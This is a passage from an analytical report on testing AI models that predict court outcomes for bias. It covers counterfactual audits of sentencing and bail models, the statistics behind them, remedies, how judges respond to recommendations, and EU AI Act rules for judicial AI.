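In the Strasbourg data, *FairLex* reports a macro-F1 of 61.3 for women in cases against Central and Eastern European states and 35.1 for men in cases against other states. This 26-point gap is four times the overall gap between women and men. Macro-F1 is lower for applicants aged 35 or under than for the middle age group in cases against Central and Eastern European states (48.1 versus 61.0), but higher in cases against other states (44.2 versus 34.7).

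Comparing two attributes together can also show where a gap comes from. In Swiss penal law, the model scores 13 points lower on appeals in Italian than on those in French, but in public law the gap is only about 1 point. A developer trying to improve the model for Italian speakers should therefore start with the penal cases. But each added attribute makes the groups smaller. Combining two genders, three age groups and two groups of states divides the 1,000 Strasbourg test cases into 12 groups, and excluding applicants whose gender or age is unknown leaves even fewer cases to compare.

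## Changing one fact about a defendant and predicting again

Men and women who appear in court have often done different things, so a gap between a model's predictions for the two groups may reflect differences in their cases rather than the defendant's sex. A counterfactual test separates these explanations. An auditor takes a case about a man, edits the text so that the defendant is a woman, changes nothing else, and runs the model again. If the predicted sentences shift in one direction across many cases, the model is responding to the edit.

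The test is also precise, because it compares each case with itself. Suppose predicted sentences have a standard deviation of 10 months, but the difference between the predictions for two versions of the same case has a standard deviation of 2 months. Comparing 100 men with 100 women would then estimate the average difference with a 95% margin of error of 2.8 months, while comparing two versions of each of 100 cases would reduce the margin to 0.4 months.

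### Designing the test

The auditor first chooses an attribute and leaves out cases where the law makes it relevant. Chinese criminal law is more lenient toward defendants under 18 or over 75, so a test for age bias has to exclude them. Occupation is irrelevant to most thefts, but it matters in official bribery because holding office is part of the offense.

The next step is to edit the text, either by adding a sentence such as "the defendant is a woman" or by changing the name. The added sentence is clear, but judgments rarely put it that way. A changed name reads more naturally, but it also suggests an age, a class and a region. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) used two names per group for this reason. One model, gemma3, rated the pain of a patient called Greg Baker at 7.67 and that of patients with other names at 7.73 to 7.83. If Greg Baker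 had been the only White man in the test, the results would have suggested that the model rated every minority patient's pain higher than a White man's. The second White man's rating was in the same range as the others, so the difference came from one name.

The auditor then repeats each query, because a language model can give different answers to identical text. Suppose a model's predicted sentence changes in 20 of 100 cases when the auditor changes the defendant from a man to a woman. If just as many predictions change when the auditor resubmits the original text, the edit may have had no effect. The direction of the changes also matters. If ten predictions rise by two months and ten fall by two, the model is inconsistent but not biased on average. If all 20 rise by two months, the model predicts sentences 0.4 months longer on average for women, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

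### Hindu and Muslim names in bail cases

In *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?*, Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues (2023) applied the method to religion. They sampled 10,000 Hindi-language bail cases from Uttar Pradesh. The court had refused bail in 64% of them. They used the facts and the lawyers' arguments but left out the judge's summary because it could reveal the decision.

The researchers used software to sort the vocabulary of the cases into 85 topics, then reduced each case to seven words: five keywords from its two main topics and two categories of crime. A very simple model, a decision tree, predicted bail from those words. Where a Hindu or Muslim name appeared among the keywords, the researchers swapped it for a name from the other community and measured the change in the predicted probability that bail would be refused.

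| Type of case | Gap after swapping the name |
|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.054 |
| Murder | 0.071 |
| Dowry | 0.38 |
| Theft | 0.48 |
| Overall | 0.237 |

In theft cases, one name could change the predicted chance of refusal by 48 percentage points. A name can strongly affect a prediction when it is one of only seven words, so the size of this gap is a poor guide to how a model that reads the whole case would behave. The name may also belong to a witness or a police officer instead of the accused.

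To find the direction of the bias, Girhepuje and colleagues tried several names in each case and counted how often the prediction flipped. Across 11 murder cases where the model had refused bail, Hindu names changed the prediction to "granted" 69 times and Muslim names 53 times. They concluded that the model favored Hindus in these cases. In three dowry cases where the model had granted bail, Hindu names changed the prediction to "refused" 22 times and Muslim names 13 times. They interpreted this as a bias against Hindus.

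A simpler explanation for the reversal is that the researchers tried more Hindu names than Muslim ones, which would also explain why Hindu names caused more flips in both directions. The results are raw counts of flips, unadjusted for the number of names tried. If 13 of 20 Hindu names flipped a case and 9 of 12 Muslim names did, the Muslim names would have had the stronger effect (75% against 65%). Even if the lists were equally long, the direction would still be uncertain because there are so few cases, and several have identical counts.

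Girhepuje and colleagues say that their results do not indicate bias in India's courts. They are right, because the test measures only how a model's predictions change when the name changes. It does show that a name can lead a model trained on court records to predict that bail will be refused.

### How JudiFair works

The Chinese benchmark JudiFair applies the same idea on a far larger scale. Hu, Xue and colleagues built it from 1,100 criminal judgments and presented it in *LLMs on Trial*, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They chose 65 attributes that should not affect a sentence, with 161 possible values between them. Rewriting each judgment once for each value gives 177,100 versions.

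Twenty-five of the attributes concern the crime and the people involved in it, such as the defendant's sex, ethnicity and wealth or the season of the offense. The other 40 concern the procedure, including the judge's age, the level of the court and whether the trial was broadcast online. Many of these never appear in Chinese judgments, so the researchers added them.

Each version contained a statement such as "Defendant is male" or "Defendant is female", and the rest of the text stayed the same. The reference version also had such a statement, so the comparison separated the effect of sex from the effect of adding words. The prompt required the model to act as a judge, treat any mitigating factor not mentioned in the text as absent, and return a sentence in months without explanation. If the added statement contradicted the facts, the model was to follow the statement.

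The researchers excluded crimes by officials when they varied education or occupation, and the very young and very old when they varied age. They list no exclusions for sex, but Chinese law defines rape as a crime against a woman, so changing the victim's sex in a rape case changes the offense. Court level is also a doubtful choice, because higher courts take the more serious cases and a model may reasonably treat a higher court as a sign of a serious case. Court level and pretrial restrictions on the defendant were among the attributes that affected the models most.

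*LLMs on Trial* uses three measures. The table gives the range of each across the 15 models that the researchers ran at a temperature of 0, the setting that makes answers least random. They tested a sixteenth model only at a temperature of 1.

| Measure | What it counts | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | Share of judgments in which changing an attribute changes the prediction | 8% to 59% (median 17%) |
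| Bias | Attributes, out of 65, that shift sentences in a consistent direction | 12 to 39 |
| Imbalanced inaccuracy | Attributes, out of 65, that change the distance from the court's sentence | 9 to 35 |

On average, 39% of the attributes concerning the crime and its participants showed bias, as did 40% of the procedural attributes. Personal characteristics affected sentences more often than other facts did.

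The third measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, mostly repeats the second, bias, although the researchers meant it to capture something different. If courts gave everyone 150 months and a model predicted 100 for men and 200 for women, the model would be biased but equally inaccurate for both. In a counterfactual test, however, only one version of the case has a real sentence. If the court sentenced a man, nobody knows what it would have given a woman who had done the same thing. And because the models were generally too harsh, anything that lengthened a prediction also tended to increase its error. Mistral NeMo, for example, predicted longer terms for women, with larger errors, and shorter terms for ethnic minorities, with smaller errors.

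### From a coefficient to months

To measure bias, the researchers fitted a regression for each model and attribute:

ln(months + 1) = *level of this case* + α × *changed attribute* + *error*

Each judgment has its own level, so the regression compares a case only with other versions of itself. Because of the logarithm, α is roughly the percentage change in (months + 1), written as a decimal. If α is 0.05, the attribute multiplies (months + 1) by e^0.05, or about 1.051. A 24-month sentence becomes 25 × 1.051 − 1 = 25.3 months, an increase of about 1.3 months.

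The next table converts the coefficients for eight models in this way. It shows how many months each model would add to a 24-month sentence.

| Model | Woman instead of man | Ethnic minority instead of Han |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | +2.9 | −3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +2.7 | −2.6 |
| Mistral NeMo | +2.0 | −3.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | +1.9 | −3.2 |
| GLM 4 Flash | +1.4 | −2.2 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 8B | +1.0 | −1.4 |
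| GLM 4 | −0.7 | +0.4 |
| Phi 4 | −0.7 | Not significant |

Some of JudiFair's attributes can serve as the harmless control edits recommended earlier. Moving the crime from the morning to the afternoon shortened GLM 4 Flash's sentences by about 0.7 months. The effects of sex are about as small for GLM 4 and Phi 4, but three to four times larger for Gemini Flash 1.5.

Changing the judge's stated savings from a million yuan to none would cut a 24-month sentence predicted by LFM 7B, a small model, by about 10 months. Real judgments don't state the judge's savings, so this effect would probably never occur in practice, but it shows how easily an irrelevant statement can change a small model's answer.

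### Whether the models copy the courts

The researchers say the models' biases tend to mirror those that earlier studies found in courts. For example, the models predict longer sentences for people without local household registration and generally predict more lenient outcomes for women.

The study's detailed results contradict its first example. In the table, at least six models gave women longer sentences, and those that gave women shorter ones had smaller effects. The second example is not much stronger. GLM 4 and Phi 4 gave longer terms to defendants registered in another province, but Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral Small 3 gave shorter ones. Also, the court research that the study cites compares rural migrants with urban residents, which is a different distinction.

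At least seven models also predicted a shorter term for a penniless defendant than for one with a million yuan in savings, a result few critics of the courts would expect. A model might treat poverty as a partial excuse for theft, as some judges would.

The same six models gave women longer terms and ethnic minorities clearly shorter ones, although the models come from five developers. Shared training text or something in the edited cases might explain this. Testing the same models with differently worded edits would help show which.

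*LLMs on Trial* also found more bias in more accurate models. Across the 15 models, the correlation between average error and the number of biased attributes was −0.70. One would expect this if models became accurate by learning the courts' sentencing patterns, including the disparities. But the correlation depends heavily on LFM 40B, which had by far the largest average error (111 months) and the fewest biased attributes (12). Without it, the correlation falls to −0.42, which could easily occur by chance with 14 models.

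LFM 40B is also a poor example of a fair model. Its answer changed in 59% of cases when an attribute changed, and a regression can't detect a small consistent effect in that much noise. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 also made bias harder to detect in other models. Phi 4's count of biased attributes fell from 39 to 12, but its inconsistency rose from 17% to 77%, so the lower count reflects more random sentences and does not benefit defendants.

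None of the models predicted sentences accurately. The average error was 64.9 months, more than five years, and the average error relative to the court's sentence was 219%. The instruction to treat unmentioned mitigating factors as absent may have made the predictions harsher. Still, a model with errors this large is unsuitable for sentencing, even if it treats all defendants alike.

### Counting biased attributes

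A test with a threshold of p = 0.1 gives a false alarm one time in ten. JudiFair makes 96 comparisons per model (161 values minus the 65 reference values), so a perfectly fair model would produce about 9.6 significant results. To decide whether a model has more than that, the researchers calculate the probability of getting *k* or more by chance:

P(at least *k*) = Σ C(96, *l*) × 0.1^*l* × 0.9^(96 − *l*), summed from *l* = *k* to 96

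Here C(96, *l*) is the number of ways to choose *l* comparisons out of 96. The probability is 25% for LFM 40B's 12 biased attributes, which is unremarkable, and close to zero for the other 14 models.

This formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, but they all use the same judgments and the same model, and comparisons for different values of one attribute share a reference version. For example, GLM 4 Flash gave slightly shorter sentences when the prosecutor was Muslim, Buddhist or Christian than when the prosecutor was an atheist. The model may react to any mention of religion, or its answers to the atheist version may happen to be a little high. If they were high by chance, all three comparisons would come out low together, and the formula would count one piece of evidence as three.

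Dependence doesn't change the expected number of false alarms, but it makes large counts more common. With independent comparisons, the count has a standard deviation of 2.9. If the results of any two comparisons had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation would be 9.5, and GLM 4's count of 27 would be less than two standard deviations above the count expected from a fair model. The true correlation has to be measured, which an auditor could do by randomly swapping the versions within each judgment many times and recounting the significant results.

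The strongest individual effects don't depend on assuming that the comparisons are independent. Without that assumption, an auditor can still divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons and accept only p-values below about 0.0005. The effects of sex and ethnicity in Gemini Flash 1.5 and Qwen2.5 7B meet this threshold. So there is good evidence that particular models respond to particular attributes, but the probabilities attached to the overall counts overstate the certainty.

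Developers can run the same audit on their own models with the free toolkit from *JustEva* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). A user gives it access to a model and chooses the attributes, or uploads predictions made elsewhere. The toolkit submits the JudiFair cases, runs the regressions and reports the three measures. Xue and colleagues tried it on three of the same models and found 27 to 30 biased attributes in each. Since the toolkit uses the formula above, a user should look at the size of each effect before the total. A developer working outside Chinese criminal law would have to write new cases and decide again which attributes are irrelevant.

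### Smaller sentencing experiments

In *Bias or Justice?*, Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025) asked three models for verdicts on one invented case. In the Polish indictment, the defendant hides a smartphone in a jacket, leaves the shop and is caught 50 meters away. For each experiment, the researchers generated 50 to 100 versions of the indictment, changing the defendant's name and sex, birthplace or education.

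| Model | Women, months | Men, months | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 6.58 | 8.86 | 0.098 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.85 | 6.00 | 0.182 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.48 | 4.97 | 0.669 |

None of these differences is significant at the usual level, although the study's summary mentions significant gender bias. The only significant result for sex was that Llama suspended men's sentences for longer periods than women's (23.4 months against 20.9, p = 0.012), and this was one of six comparisons. Random variation was much larger, with Mixtral's sentences for men ranging from 0 to 40 months for the same theft.

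The other two experiments have design or reporting problems. Mixtral predicted 5.3 months for a law graduate and 8.0 for someone with a technical secondary education, but the researchers had also changed the defendant's job and wage. In the birthplace experiment, the figures for Mixtral and Llama are almost identical, probably because of a copying error. Gemma predicted 2.4 months for women born in the Middle East or Africa and 4.5 for women born in Warsaw, a large difference in favor of the foreign-born.

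*Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested the effect of a defendant's sexual orientation. Across 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six language models, heterosexual defendants got longer sentences on average than LGBTQ defendants. The difference was concentrated in scenarios where orientation mattered to the story, which makes it harder to interpret because changing the orientation may also change a legal factor. For example, if a man hits someone who has insulted him for being gay, a judge could treat the insult as provocation.

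In JudiFair, the effect was often reversed. Phi 4 and Llama 3.1 8B gave gay and bisexual defendants sentences about 4% to 5% longer than those they gave heterosexual defendants. The direction of a bias can therefore depend on the model, the country and the wording, and a developer can't infer it from someone else's test.

In the ICML study, the defendant's orientation affected the sentences the models predicted, but none of the models' written explanations mentioned it.

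Bias may be less of a problem where models have less discretion. *JUDICIOUS* asked six older Chinese models to name the charge in 550 cases, most of them written by a language model, and then in 7,150 versions that described the defendant's age, wealth, looks, sex or sexual orientation. The share of correct charges almost always stayed within four percentage points. This fits the earlier observation that judges have the most discretion over prison terms. However, the study did not test prison terms, because the models predicted them too badly.

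The one large exception was Lawyer-LLaMA, a legal model whose accuracy in predicting charges fell by 57 percentage points when the text described the defendant as good-looking. It also appeared extremely lenient, but the study's leniency score counts missing or unusable answers as lenient. The model may have stopped naming charges when the description was included, so auditors should report failed answers separately.

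Irrelevant information that isn't about the defendant can also change a model's predictions. Xie, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, added social media sentiment to labor disputes and compared the models' awards with those in 10,000 Chinese judgments. The models' awards already differed from the real ones, and adding public opinion widened the gap, often by inflating the compensation.

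*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026) is more favorable to language models. It found that their sentences correlated strongly with those of real courts, were similarly severe, and were consistent across runs and across models. Differences in the cases, models and prompts could all contribute to the contrast with JudiFair's five-year errors. But a strong correlation doesn't rule out bias. If a model copied every court sentence but added 10% for one group, its sentences would still correlate almost perfectly with the courts'.

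These results also go out of date quickly. The newest model in JudiFair dates from January 2025, and *LLMs on Trial* found no sign that later releases were less biased, but its sample covers only a year. More recent evidence from medicine is mixed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, from November 2026, found no model that gave Black and Hispanic names both lower pain ratings and fewer strong opioids than White men's names. It cites another medical audit in which attributes that carry a stigma made a harmful difference but race did not. A sentencing test should therefore include attributes such as addiction or homelessness, and a developer should rerun it on the exact model version people will use.

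### Prompting as a remedy

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be fair. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?*, adding general legal principles to the prompt reduced but did not eliminate the difference between heterosexual and LGBTQ defendants. *LLMs on Trial* did not systematically compare prompts. It tested one reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 32B, which works through a problem before answering. That model showed bias on 22 attributes, fewer than most of the other models but far more than chance would produce.

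A developer who tries a new prompt should compare the size of the gap and its margin of error before and after the change. The number of statistically significant attributes can fall just because the new prompt made the answers more erratic, as raising the temperature does.

Another approach is to hide the attribute. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' decisions on the same scenarios with and without information about race and gender. Including the information shifted GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 logits, in one direction or the other. A logit is the logarithm of the odds, so an increase of that size would raise a probability from 50% to 98%. The answers of a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, shifted by an average of 1.34 logits, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 79%. Some of this shift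 consistently favored certain groups. The study proposes self-blinding, in which the model relies on the answer it would give without the information.

Developers can also average the predictions across versions of a case. If a model predicts 24 months for a man and 26 for a woman on the same facts, the system can run both versions and return 25. The defendant's stated sex then can't affect the result, whatever the prompt. This requires an extra query for each additional value, and it makes the counterfactual test useless as a check because averaging guarantees that the system passes. Like blinding, it also leaves proxies for sex in the text.

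### What a pass leaves open

A biased model can pass if the test has too few cases. If the difference between two versions of a case has a standard deviation of 6 months, a test on 100 cases has a margin of error of 1.2 months and could easily miss a bias of one month. With JudiFair's 1,100 judgments, the margin is about 0.35 months. A biased model can also pass if the test covers only some kinds of cases. The Indian model would have looked nearly fair if Girhepuje and colleagues had tested only murder and drug cases.

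Changing a defendant's stated attribute does not change proxies for it, such as the district, the court and the criminal record, so a model that relies on those proxies can still pass the test.

Some edits produce implausible cases. One of the Indian cases had the keywords "Mohammad", "cow slaughter" and "animals". If most such cases in the training data involved Muslims, giving the accused a Hindu name creates a combination that is rare in that data, and the model's prediction may be close to arbitrary. In the Polish indictment, the thief says he could not afford the phone, which is less believable from a well-paid graduate than from a warehouse worker. An auditor can ask lawyers to read a sample of the edited cases and discard those that contradict themselves. Editing the proxies too, so that the name, district and occupation fit together, makes the case more realistic, but then the auditor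 cannot attribute a change in the prediction to a single fact.

A counterfactual test also can't show where a bias came from. Sexual orientation changed the sentences that several models gave, but Chinese judgments rarely record it, so those models must have learned the association at least partly from other text. Correcting the court data would not remove this bias, and auditing the court record would not have found it. Anyone who uses a general language model to predict judgments therefore has to test attributes that courts rarely record.

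## Deciding whether and where a model may be used

Whether a model is acceptable depends on who will see its predictions and what they can do with them, as well as on its test results. A prediction that a court will treat someone unfairly can be useful to that person's lawyer, but it may help cause the unfair treatment if the judge sees it.

### Four uses

| Use | Harm if the model reproduces a disparity | Who can correct it | Tests that matter most |
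|---|---|---|---|
| Advising a litigant | People drop good claims or settle for too little | A lawyer who knows why the forecast is low | Forecasts from documents that predate the judgment; calibration for each group |
| Helping a judge | The disparity enters a new judgment | The judge, then an appeal court | Counterfactual tests that also change proxies; a trial of how judges' decisions change |
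| Flagging unusual sentences | Judges who treat groups equally get warnings | The judge and whoever reviews the flags | Flags for each group, counted separately as "too harsh" and "too lenient" |
| Auditing courts | An unfair pattern passes for normal practice | Researchers with access to the data | Gaps before and after each adjustment; comparison with random groups |

Suppose a member of group A and a member of group B each claim 10,000 euros on the same facts, and courts find for members of A 60% of the time and for members of B 40% of the time. Ignoring costs, an accurate model's predictions make the claims worth 6,000 and 4,000 euros. If the lawyers on both sides rely on the model, the claimant from B settles for 2,000 euros less than the claimant from A, and no judge hears the case.

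Changing the forecast to 50% for both could hurt the claimant from B, because she might refuse an offer of 4,500 euros and go to a trial that is worth 4,000 to her on average. The forecast should stay accurate, but her lawyer needs to know why it is low in order to choose between gathering more evidence, if evidence is missing, and filing an appeal or a complaint, if the cause is unequal treatment. A litigant without a lawyer may see only the forecast and not learn the reason for it.

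Software that flags unusual sentences can put pressure on the wrong judges. In the earlier example, courts gave group A 12 months and group B 15 on the same facts. Suppose a program trained on those sentences flags any sentence more than two months from its prediction. If it predicts 12 months for A and 15 for B, a judge who gives everyone 12 months gets a "too lenient" warning for every member of B, while a judge who gives B 15 months gets none. If it predicts 13.5 months for everyone, it flags neither judge. It flags the 15-month sentences only if someone sets the reference at 12 months, which requires deciding which group the courts treated correctly.

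An auditor looking for disparities in a court's past decisions wants the model to pick them up. A model built to describe those decisions becomes dangerous if the court starts using it to guide new ones.

### What a prediction tells a judge

Supporters of prediction tools for judges expect the tools to make decisions faster and more consistent. The case for speed is strong where people wait in prison for a decision. *IBPS* (Srivastava, Raj and colleagues, 2025) reports that people awaiting trial make up more than 75% of India's prisoners, and that the median bail application in the High Court of Jammu and Kashmir takes 156 days. Valvoda and colleagues, who oppose automating judges, accept that refusing all use of language technology in law could be a moral failure, like withholding a new medical treatment.

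The case for consistency starts from the fact that judges already look at what their colleagues do. If most of them would decide a case one way, that is some reason to think that way is right. A judge might use a model trained on thousands of decisions to learn what most colleagues would do, and depart from it only for a special reason.

In *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, Bex and Prakken (2021) argue that a bare prediction can't do this. Suppose the court imposed prison in 80% of the test cases where a model predicted it. Applying that figure to future cases assumes that judges will keep deciding on the same grounds, that the mix of cases will stay the same, and that the model got its test answers for the right reasons.

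Even then, the 80% describes a set of cases, not the one in front of the judge. Bex and Prakken compare this to drawing a ball from an urn that holds 80% red balls and 20% blue ones. Someone who knows only these percentages should expect a red ball. But if someone put the red balls in first, then added the blue ones without mixing them, the ball on top is probably blue. A judge who has read the file is like someone who knows how the urn was filled, and it would be irrational for her to rely on the 80% instead.

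The 80% may also come mostly from cases in which the judge needs no help:

| Cases where the model predicts prison | Number | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 60 | 59 | 98% |
| Hard cases | 40 | 21 | 53% |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80% |

In hard cases, the prediction is little better than chance. A judge must study a case to know whether it is hard, and Bex and Prakken say she can ignore the prediction once she has done so.

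A developer could reply by reporting accuracy for each type of case. Bex and Prakken think this is a good idea in theory, but sorting cases by type requires working out which legal reasons matter, and the resulting groups may be too small for reliable figures. A developer could also report the model's probability for the case. Bex and Prakken answer that a model can give a high probability to a wrong prediction. Calibration tests can check for this, but they measure only how often the model is right across all cases with the same score, so the judge still has to decide whether her case is typical of that group.

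The urn example shows that a judge shouldn't rely on the percentage alone, but it can still be useful when her own reading leaves her undecided. Someone with only a vague rumor about how the urn was filled should still take the 80% into account. But to combine a prediction with her own view without counting any facts twice, the judge would have to know how much of the prediction rests on facts she has already considered, and she can't tell this from the percentage alone.

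A judge decides a case, while a model predicts what a judge would decide, so its prediction counts as correct even when the decision is unlawful. If every judge followed the model, its accuracy would rise to 100% without any decision becoming more lawful. Supporters sometimes draw a comparison with medicine, where doctors may have to consult software that recognizes skin cancer better than they do. Bex and Prakken reply that the doctor and the software perform the same task, and a microscope can show which was right.

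They conclude that judges should not use tools that can't explain their predictions in legal terms. If a tool does give legal reasons, the judge should weigh those reasons and disregard that the prediction came from a program with good test scores. When they wrote in 2021, text-based predictors gave no such reasons. Today's language models write them easily, so they meet the condition in form. But a model's stated reasons can leave out what actually changed its prediction, as the experiments with defendants' sexual orientation showed. A judge can check whether the stated reasons are good law, but they don't show her whether the model would have recommended less for someone else.

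Bex and Prakken limit their argument to judges deciding individual cases. It doesn't count against a lawyer's forecast, because a lawyer does want to know what the court will do.

### Judges as lawmakers

Valvoda and colleagues object instead that common law judges shape the law as well as apply it, because their decisions bind later courts. A model trained on past judgments reflects how courts have already decided, but developing the law requires moral and political choices. People reasonably disagree about those choices, and the public must be able to understand and contest the reasons for them. A lawyer's arguments can be tested more simply, by whether they persuade judges. Valvoda and colleagues therefore consider tools for lawyers more promising than tools for judges.

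This argument is strongest for supreme courts and weakest for routine work. A magistrate who sentences a shoplifter rarely makes new law, and Valvoda and colleagues say that lower judges are expected to apply the rules that higher courts set. They describe a proposal to automate the lower courts and keep human judges for appeals. But appeal courts usually treat the facts as settled, and they hear only the cases that someone appeals. If a model added three months to 1,000 sentences and 5% of the defendants appealed, 950 sentences would never reach a human judge.

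Valvoda and colleagues expect better technology to ease some of their concerns, such as models' weak explanations, but others would remain even if a model matched the best judges. Power would move from thousands of separate judges to whoever runs the system, a single fault could spread through all the courts, and it would be harder to say who was responsible for a decision.

A disparity is also harder to find when all judges follow the same model. Suppose one judge in ten adds three months to the sentences of people in group B, and the other nine treat everyone alike. Group B's sentences are then 0.3 months too long on average, and comparing the judges can reveal the cause. If all ten then follow a model trained on their combined decisions, the average gap may stay at 0.3 months, but comparing the judges no longer reveals the cause because they all produce the same gap.

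### How judges respond to recommendations

Most rules for courts allow a model to make recommendations if a judge makes the final decision. This protects defendants only if judges notice bad recommendations and reject them. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem*, which reviews court AI to draw lessons for Ukraine, describes two US federal judges who withdrew rulings in 2025. An intern had used ChatGPT for one ruling and a clerk had used Perplexity for the other, and the rulings contained invented quotations or referred to the wrong parties. Lawyers found the mistakes after the judges had issued the rulings. Two incidents can't show how often judges miss such mistakes. But anyone can check a quotation against its source, and there is no similar way to spot an unjustified extra month in a recommended sentence.

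Judges don't have to copy what software recommends, though. They may go lower because of mitigating facts, or higher to deter offenders.

To measure the tool's influence, a court could show its recommendation to judges in a random half of cases and compare the sentences in the two halves. Counting how often judges follow the recommendation would not measure influence, because a judge who gives the recommended ten months might have given ten months anyway, and a judge who gives twelve might have given eight without seeing the recommendation.

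The comparison should cover each group, because judges can create a disparity by departing from neutral recommendations. Suppose a tool recommends 12 months for everyone. Judges reduce this to 9 months for 40 of 100 defendants in group A but for only 10 of 100 in group B, although the cases are alike. The average sentence is 10.8 months in group A and 11.7 in group B. No counterfactual test of the tool would detect this disparity, because the tool recommends the same sentence for everyone.

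The design of the interface may matter too. According to *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem*, pilots in Singapore's small-claims courts withhold the software's suggestions until a person has written an outline, and registrars check samples of the output for accuracy and differences between groups. Recording the judge's view first also lets an auditor compare the judge's view before and after seeing the suggestions in each case.

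### Systems in use and on paper

Courts in Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, began testing a sentencing tool in 2020, at first only for drug possession and rape. Its developer, a company owned by the state of Sarawak, trained it on cases from 2014 to 2019 and removed race from the inputs. An auditor would still have to test whether the remaining inputs reveal race, and would need a record of defendants' race kept outside the model to do so. Five years of cases from two states may also include too few people from smaller groups to check the results for those groups.

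Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which runs the courts, opened an AI sentencing information system in 2023. Software extracts sentencing factors from past judgments, and users can enter the factors of a new case to see the sentences courts gave in similar ones. A range of past sentences is more informative than a single recommended number because it shows how much judges differ. But the factors come from judges' descriptions, so if judges describe similar defendants differently, the system would compare new defendants with the wrong cases.

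In China, the Supreme People's Court has since 2020 required judges to search for similar cases in certain circumstances, and some courts also use software that warns a judge when a planned sentence departs from those in similar cases. According to *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem*, AI has also begun to recommend judgments in summary proceedings in some places. American risk scores inform a human judge, and the Supreme People's Court stated in 2022 that AI may assist judges but not decide for them, so Valvoda and colleagues overstate when they write that automated judges "already sentence people" in the United States and China. The software's warnings still deserve close study because Wang and colleagues found large regional differences in Chinese sentences for some crimes. Whether the software flags a sentence could therefore depend on whether it compares that sentence with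 others from the province or from the whole country.

The Indian Bail Prediction System is a research proposal that no court has adopted. Srivastava and colleagues built it from 150,430 bail judgments by five High Courts. They used Microsoft's phi-4 language model to extract facts, arguments, statutes and other details from each judgment, then trained the same model to predict the outcome and write reasons. The version trained on both the cases and the text of the statutes was the most accurate, at 79%.

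This is a modest result, because always predicting that bail is granted would be right about 74% of the time across the dataset. Courts granted 76.7% of applications for regular bail and 72.9% of those for anticipatory bail, which protects people from arrest. If the 79% comes from the 100 test cases that legal experts annotated, as the study's description suggests, its margin of error is about 8 points, so the model may be no better than that constant prediction. Some of the model's inputs, such as the arguments for and against bail, come from the judgment and could reveal the outcome.

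Srivastava and colleagues don't report the model's results for any group of applicants. The dataset's 13 variables don't include religion, caste or sex, so nobody could calculate results for those groups without adding data. Age is included, but only 34.2% of the records have a valid age. Courts granted bail to 84.1% of applicants aged 65 or over and to 67.7% of those aged 18 to 30. Different offenses may explain part of this gap, because the younger group accounts for about half of the rape cases, where courts grant bail less often. The researchers don't adjust for the offense or test whether the model widens the gap.

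The most serious omission is the results on religion. Girhepuje and colleagues found that a Hindu or Muslim name could change a simpler model's bail predictions. Srivastava and colleagues want their system to complement judges and reduce delays. But if a court heard the applications with the highest predicted chances of bail first, applicants whom the predictions were biased against would wait longer in prison, even if judges then decided every application fairly.

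### The law in late 2026

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties, short of a ban, on uses it classes as high-risk. These include the use of AI by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to a specific case. Recital 61, part of the Act's preamble, gives the risks of bias, error and opacity as the reason. Providers of such systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, document the system, keep logs and make human oversight possible.

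These duties will apply from December 2, 2027, after the European Union moved their start date in a July 2026 amendment to the Act. A system already in use by that date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A court that installs a sentencing tool in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

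One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late. *European Parliament Research's AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, says the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have published only one standard, on quality management. A developer who follows a published standard can presume that the system complies with the duties that standard covers, but most of those duties have no published standard.

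The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives examples for courts:

| System | Status |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or a small-claims decision | High-risk |
| Suggests an outcome from similar past cases | High-risk |
| Selects precedents by analyzing the facts of a case | High-risk |
| Sorts incoming claims by type, without judging admissibility | Exempt |
| Points out facts that a judge's finished draft doesn't address | Exempt |
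| Searches case law by keyword, transcribes hearings or removes names | Exempt or outside the category |

A model that recommends a sentence to a judge clearly falls in the high-risk category. Software that warns a judge before judgment that a sentence is unusual probably does too. It resembles the exempt tools that check a finished draft, but that exemption covers only tools that don't influence how the judge resolves the facts, and the warning is meant to make the judge reconsider the sentence.

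According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 exclude lawyers' own tools, such as those used to advise litigants, from the category because lawyers don't act on behalf of a court. A statistical audit by outside researchers seems to fall outside it for the same reason.

The amended Act also helps auditors obtain sensitive data. European law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, which is one reason developers may be unable to calculate results by group. Under the new article 4a, providers of high-risk systems may use such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and where other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The deletion rule could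 make it difficult to repeat an audit, so the auditor should keep the group totals and the code.

Since 2019, France has banned using judges' names to evaluate or predict their behavior, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. The ban protects judges from pressure and stops litigants from shopping for a favorable judge. But it also restricts audits, because outsiders can't publish a comparison showing that a named judge is harsher on a particular group. An audit can avoid naming judges by comparing regions or types of case. In 2023, the Consultative Council of European Judges, a Council of Europe body, also rejected tools that profile individual judges or predict their behavior.

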